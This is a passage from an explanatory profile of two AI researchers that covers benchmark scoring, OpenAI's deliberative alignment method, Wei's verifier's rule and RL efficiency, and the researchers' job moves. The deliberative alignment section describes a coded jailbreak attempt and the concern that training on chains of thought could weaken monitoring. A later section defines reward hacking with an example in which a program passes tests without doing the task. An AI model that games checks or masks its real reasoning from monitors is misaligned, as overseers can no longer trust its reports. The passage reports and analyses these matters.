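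Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 50 unanswered. If it guessed on those 50, with a 30% chance of being right each time, it would on average add 15 correct answers and 35 wrong ones.

| Strategy | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Points, losing 1 per error | Points, losing 9 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% | 10 | −150 |
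| Guess | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | −10 | −450 |

Guessing raises the F-score even though most of the guesses are false. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess always raises the expected F-score if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but much less likely guesses can raise it too. Each extra guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. It therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, which is only 20% for the model in the table. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

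The choice of score also changes how the first real results rank. The last column below subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the same as a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
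| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |

GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did much worse under any penalty for wrong answers. All five models gave more wrong answers than right ones, partly because the writers had chosen questions that such models got wrong.

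Wei and colleagues also tested calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one test, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. All the models overstated their confidence, though the larger ones did so less. In the other test, the researchers asked each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer was about equal to its accuracy, which made frequency a better guide to that model's reliability than its stated confidence.

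### Criticism and later scores

Question writers repeated themselves despite the checks. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported that the original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The Google team cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers again.

Near the end of that process, the Google team dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That share is four times the original estimate of errors, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The team had by then favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions are likely to be overrepresented among those.

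Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score on the new version, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3. It attempted about a third of the questions and got 54% of those right, almost as high a rate as Gemini's. Models with search tools answer nearly every question correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model can recall unaided.

Scores have risen since. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on the cleaned set. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* lists 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 on the original questions in February 2026.

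Scores are still hard to compare because models abstain at very different rates. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began instructing every model not to abstain. This makes the models' factual knowledge easier to compare, but the test no longer measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the answer, which was Wei and colleagues' other aim.

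A newer test by the firm Artificial Analysis has the same aim and penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. In its early 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly (56% and 55%), but their overall scores were 16 and 33 on a scale from −100 to 100.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

SimpleQA is too easy for a model that can search the web. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark with Wei as first author and Chung as seventh of ten, has questions that are hard even for models that can browse. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography, that people wrote to have short, easily verified answers.

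An invented example is a question asking for a television series that ran for one season, had a theme song by a former schoolteacher and lost its lead actor after four episodes. Finding it could mean looking through thousands of series, but three searches are enough to check a proposed title. Those searches would not rule out a second series that also fits, a weakness of any question of this kind.

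The BrowseComp team confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the questions. By 2026 the best systems could solve about nine in ten. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and Sol at 90.4% when each works as a single agent.

Small differences between such scores mean little unless the setup is the same. In an earlier entry in Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team of agents. The search engine and the number of searches allowed also vary. In tests by OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, the best combination in August 2026 scored 89.0%, with a margin of error of roughly two to three points. The full benchmark is expensive for university groups to run, and one group made a version with 120 questions.

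### Deliberative alignment

Chung and Wei are also among the 15 authors of a paper on safety training from December 2024. Developers had usually taught a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to infer the rules. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company describes teaching a reasoning model the rules themselves and training it to apply them in its chain of thought. The method has four stages:

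1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Developers give this model a range of prompts, each with the relevant safety rules attached. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor results.
3. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and finetune the model on what remains. It has to learn to recall the rules, because it no longer sees them.
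4. In RL, the second model scores new answers against the rules, and training reinforces the better ones.

People write the rules but do not have to write or label the answers. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes it in its chain of thought and finds a question about how to take payments the police cannot trace. It identifies the code as a trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

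A test of such training has to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. OpenAI's launch results for o1-preview covered both. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) | 0.220 | 0.840 |
| Tricks collected from people | 0.770 | 0.960 |
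| XSTest (harmless requests that may look harmful) | 0.924 | 0.976 |
| OpenAI's own harmless borderline requests | 0.910 | 0.930 |

o1-preview was much harder to trick and also refused fewer harmless requests. In the December paper, o1 also did better on this combination than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These comparisons do not separate the effect of learning the rules from that of being a better reasoner, because the other models differed from o1 in both respects.

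*On deliberative alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the results but points out that they cover only whether a model follows a content policy. They do not show whether a capable model would deceive its developers or pursue a goal in ways that no written rule had anticipated. The tricks in the tests also predate this kind of training, so attackers could design new ones against the chain of thought. Because a model does the scoring in RL, an early mistake could grow with each round. OpenAI does compare the finished model with human judgments, but this catches only faults that people can recognize in the answers.

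Stage 3 is also in some tension with what OpenAI wrote three months earlier, when it launched o1. OpenAI said then that it hoped to monitor chains of thought for signs of manipulation, and that it therefore could not train them to comply with its policies. Stage 3 trains on chains of thought about those policies. A model that has learned to write about the rules may keep doing so even when something else determines its answer, which would make monitoring less informative.

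Later research suggests that the training does not fully replace what a model learned before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a safety gap remained after deliberative alignment and attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, the model from which the training started. This fits the LessWrong post's concern that good rules do little to repair a model with deeper faults.

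### Their public record on AI risk

Neither Chung nor Wei has published much about AI risk, and their views on it cannot be inferred from their names on the deliberative alignment paper. OpenAI's o1 credits list 12 of the paper's 15 authors under safety work. The other three, Chung, Wei and Hongyu Ren, were foundational contributors to the reasoning research, so they may have joined the paper through their work on the model itself.

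Wei lists a 2024 note called "Value of safety research" in *Thoughts*, but the title alone does not show his view. He mentions safety once in his slides from the period, in an imagined prompt requesting the code, documentation and research paper for "the best way to make AI safe" from a future model. He uses it as an example of a problem that a model might usefully spend weeks or months thinking about. Chung describes his research at OpenAI as reasoning and agents, and includes the deliberative alignment paper in his publication list without comment.

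## July 2025 to November 2026: reinforcement learning, the move to Meta and Wei's departure

In mid-July 2025, the week news broke that they were leaving OpenAI for Meta, Wei and Chung each published their thoughts on where AI was going. Wei wrote about which tasks reinforcement learning can teach a model. Chung talked about what people could do with AI agents, which carry out work in many steps on their own.

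### Wei's verifier's rule

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls "asymmetry of verification". A team of engineers would need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. By contrast, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write.

The difference matters for RL because training requires a way to judge whether each attempt deserves a reward. In "Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule", Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He listed five conditions that make a task verifiable, which the table applies to two of his examples: fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, and finding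 out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is healthy.

| Condition | Hexagons | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly, since people may weigh energy, weight and lifespan differently |
| Fast to verify: a check takes seconds | Yes, a program measures the result | No, a trial takes years |
| Scalable: many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | No, each diet needs its own volunteers |
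| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Yes, the size is the thing to be minimized | No, health depends on much besides diet |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Yes, by size | Partly, but only after the trial |

Wei himself mentions only the years a diet trial would take, but the diet does badly on the other conditions too.

People can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

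The hexagon problem comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei described as a clever form of guess-and-check. Researchers usually test a model on problems it has not seen, to check that it has learned something general. Wei pointed out that nobody minds if a system learns to solve only one problem when that problem is valuable and unsolved. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that met all five conditions. He thought the rule also covered physical problems, such as finding a better catalyst, if people built ways to measure the results quickly and in large numbers.

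### Learning "on-policy"

On July 16, Wei posted an essay on what RL had taught him about his own life, which VCPost (2025) quoted in its report on the move. In RL, a model learns "on-policy" when it learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's. Wei wanted models to imitate people only at the start, when they might otherwise never succeed and so earn no reward. After that, he wanted them to learn on-policy, because their strengths differ from people's.

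Wei had long studied successful people and tried to copy them. He eventually decided that he would never surpass someone who relied on strengths he lacked, such as a researcher whose bold experiments worked because that person had written the underlying code. Wei's own strengths were reading a lot of data and running ablations, experiments that test the effect of individual components. While collecting one dataset, he spent a few days reading the data and giving each annotator personal feedback. In 2025 he spent a month testing, one by one, decisions he had made on instinct while working on Deep Research.

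The comparison is limited because a person, unlike a model, cannot fail thousands of times with little harm. But Wei argues in "AI research is a max-performance domain" that failure matters unusually little in his own field, because a researcher's reputation rests on perhaps their five best works, not on their average. He says the advice would suit a soccer defender much less, since one mistake can lose the game.

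### Chung: AI as leverage

On July 15, Chung posted a talk he had given while still at OpenAI. He opened with a picture of a flower bud, which doesn't visibly change in ten minutes but eventually becomes a rose. Chung thinks people notice changes over minutes but miss those that take years, perhaps because only the fast ones mattered for survival. AI moves quickly for a technology but still takes years to change things, so even people who consider it important may underestimate it.

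His main idea was leverage, meaning any mechanism that turns a small change in input, or none, into a large change in output. He took three kinds from the investor Naval Ravikant: capital, other people's labor, and code and media. For capital, his example was a buyer who puts $200,000 into a million-dollar property and borrows the other $800,000. If the price doubles, the buyer keeps $1.2 million after repaying the loan, six times the original stake before interest. Without the loan, the money would only have doubled. Code can increase output with no further input, since another user can download an app while its author is asleep.

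An AI agent combines labor with code. It does work that would otherwise require hiring a person, and users can add more agents by copying them. Chung expected agents to become the main source of new wealth and to favor small teams. Adding one person to a group of 100 does not reliably raise its output by 1%, because people have to coordinate, and he had already seen companies of 10 or 20 people earn hundreds of millions of dollars. He also said that competition erodes the advantage of every new kind of leverage. By that reasoning, early users of agents should gain the most, and the gains should shrink as more people use them.

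Chung also said that he spent hours at weekends asking ChatGPT about unfamiliar subjects, and that it could explain one concept without his having to read a whole textbook. As learning gets easier, he said, knowledge becomes less scarce and curiosity more valuable. He argued that society pays for what is scarce, so it does not reward even an extraordinary ability like human vision, which almost everyone has.

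He considered scientific progress the most important use of AI. Experts know much about narrow subjects but often do not know whom to ask about the rest, so AI might find new results just by connecting what separate specialists already know. He also expected future models to produce their own ideas and work on research without stopping.

Chung's argument for agents is weakest on how to check their work. Ten copies of an agent produce ten times as much work, but a user benefits only if someone can tell which parts are right. Wei's rule suggests that agents will multiply output most where a program can do the checking. Elsewhere, people have to review the results, and their time limits how much useful work gets done.

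### How verifier's rule has fared

The best evidence for Wei's rule has come from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, another old problem. OpenAI reports in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026) that it had a Lean version one day after finding the proof.

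Formal proofs meet Wei's first four conditions but do not obviously meet the fifth, a continuous reward, because a proof is either valid or not and an almost finished one earns nothing. For benchmarks, Wei gets a continuous score by averaging right and wrong answers over many problems. Developers can train a model that way on problems with known solutions, but a single open problem has no such average. A continuous reward therefore helps in training, but the final task evidently does not need to provide one.

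According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that solving the Riemann hypothesis marked the arrival of superintelligence. Wei's rule suggests a more cautious reading, because AI should do best at mathematics with a proof checker, and success there is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

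Wei's own evidence was less convincing. He pointed out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also noted that a benchmark that is hard to grade would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers therefore have few scores for hard-to-verify tasks and cannot tell from popular benchmarks whether AI does worse on those tasks.

A more serious problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose developers train a model to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, and they test the program on the numbers from 2 to 20. A program that accepts only 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 passes every test but wrongly rejects 23. The tests are objective, fast and easy to run in bulk, and the share passed gives a continuous score. They fail only Wei's fourth condition, that the check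 must track quality.

A check may track quality well for programs written by people but stop doing so once training searches for anything that passes. Wei could reply that his rule already excludes such cases, but developers may not discover the problem until a model has exploited it. His Instagram example has this weakness, since a visitor can see that the site works but not whether it stores passwords carelessly. Wei was aware of the general problem and titled a 2025 note "Unstoppable RL optimization vs unhackable RL environment".

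Wei expected the rule to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), describes such a gap, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The evaluation group METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Both can be right if AI is improving more slowly on open-ended tasks. METR's finding rules out the strongest reading of Wei's rule, that AI improves only where answers are easy to check. Some skills may carry over from checkable tasks, and developers can have a model grade answers against written criteria, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment.

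### Is RL an efficient way to use computation?

Wei's rule concerns which tasks RL can teach, not how much computation the training takes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL makes poor use of extra computation. He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to reason raised its score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much.

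Ord wrote that RL had still been good value because developers started with so little of it. The table shows his reasoning, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

| RL computation | Total training cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the cost of training, while the third makes training more than five times as expensive. Ord thought that xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025. He expected further progress to come mostly from letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

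RL is inefficient partly because a reward carries little information. In pretraining, a model learns from every word of the text, whereas in RL it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per attempt, and if it never succeeds, to zero. This is why Wei wanted imitation to come first. His claim that verifiable tasks let a network learn the most is reasonable when comparing RL tasks, but RL is still less informative than pretraining.

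Progress has not slowed in the way Ord's argument might suggest. A year later, METR reported that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. This does not refute Ord, because METR's figure combines gains from RL, longer reasoning and better pretraining. But his estimate is based largely on one mathematics exam and assumes that training methods remain about as efficient. Better tasks and algorithms could produce larger gains from the same amount of computation.

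### The move to Meta

WIRED broke the news of the move. According to OODA Loop's *Meta reportedly scores two more high-profile OpenAI researchers*, two unnamed sources told WIRED that Wei would join Meta's new superintelligence lab, while Chung "may also join". OpenAI had deactivated both men's Slack profiles. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* and The Decoder soon reported, without this distinction, that both had left for Meta.

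Yahoo Finance's *12 executives, researchers, others who left OpenAI in 2025* (2025) later confirmed that Wei had gone to Meta in July. It gave the same month and destination for Zhiqing Sun, one of the two research leads on Deep Research, but the timing does not show that Sun, Wei and Chung planned their moves together. Hongyu Ren, who had worked with Chung and Wei on o1, had left for Meta in June.

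Neither man explained the decision to join Meta in what he wrote that week. Wei's essay on taking one's own path could be read as an explanation, but it does not mention Meta. The Decoder relayed a report that some of Meta's offers were worth up to $300 million over four years, but it gave no figure for Wei or Chung.

Wei worked in TBD Lab, one of four teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes TBD Lab as a small team under Wang that trains and scales Meta's models. In *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive gave the core team no top-down deadlines and compared its work to "a group science project".

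The lab's first results were respectable but did not put Meta in the lead. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model yet, and in November Hindustan Times still placed the Muse models behind their rivals. Wei was in TBD Lab, so he probably worked on them, but his membership does not show what he did. Even less is known about Chung's work at Meta.

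### Wei joins Mercor

On November 18, 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced on X that Wei was joining the company, according to the Chinese technology report *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (机器之心, 2026). Wei had been at Meta for about 16 months. His new position is chief scientist, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) article *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor*.

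Mercor is a San Francisco company that sells training data and related services to AI developers. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that it planned to open an office in Asia and wanted Chinese developers among its customers. 信報 put its valuation at $20 billion after a $750 million funding round the week before Wei's move. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer after a security breach.

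Wei's stated reason was that more and more companies are training AI models and that data will shape what comes next. He had an obvious interest in promoting his new employer's product, but the view fits his earlier work on SimpleQA and BrowseComp, which both depended on carefully written questions with checkable answers. Under verifier's rule, such work is also valuable for training, since Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build an RL environment.

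The rule also suggests what kinds of data AI developers will want to buy. A model that learns from its own attempts needs fewer human-written solutions, but it still needs problems and a reliable way to grade its answers. In law or medicine, that takes experts who can describe a good answer. Wei had learned that such specialized work can go unnoticed when his benchmark of tissue images received only 40 citations, almost none from outside medical image analysis. He noted, though, that interest in a specialized test can grow once people see why the subject matters, as happened with programming.

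Chung appears to have stayed at Meta. His homepage still listed OpenAI as his employer in January 2026, but it was probably out of date by then. IQ.wiki's *Hyung Won Chung*, a weak source, placed him at Meta Superintelligence Labs as of May 2026. There is no known report of his leaving since.
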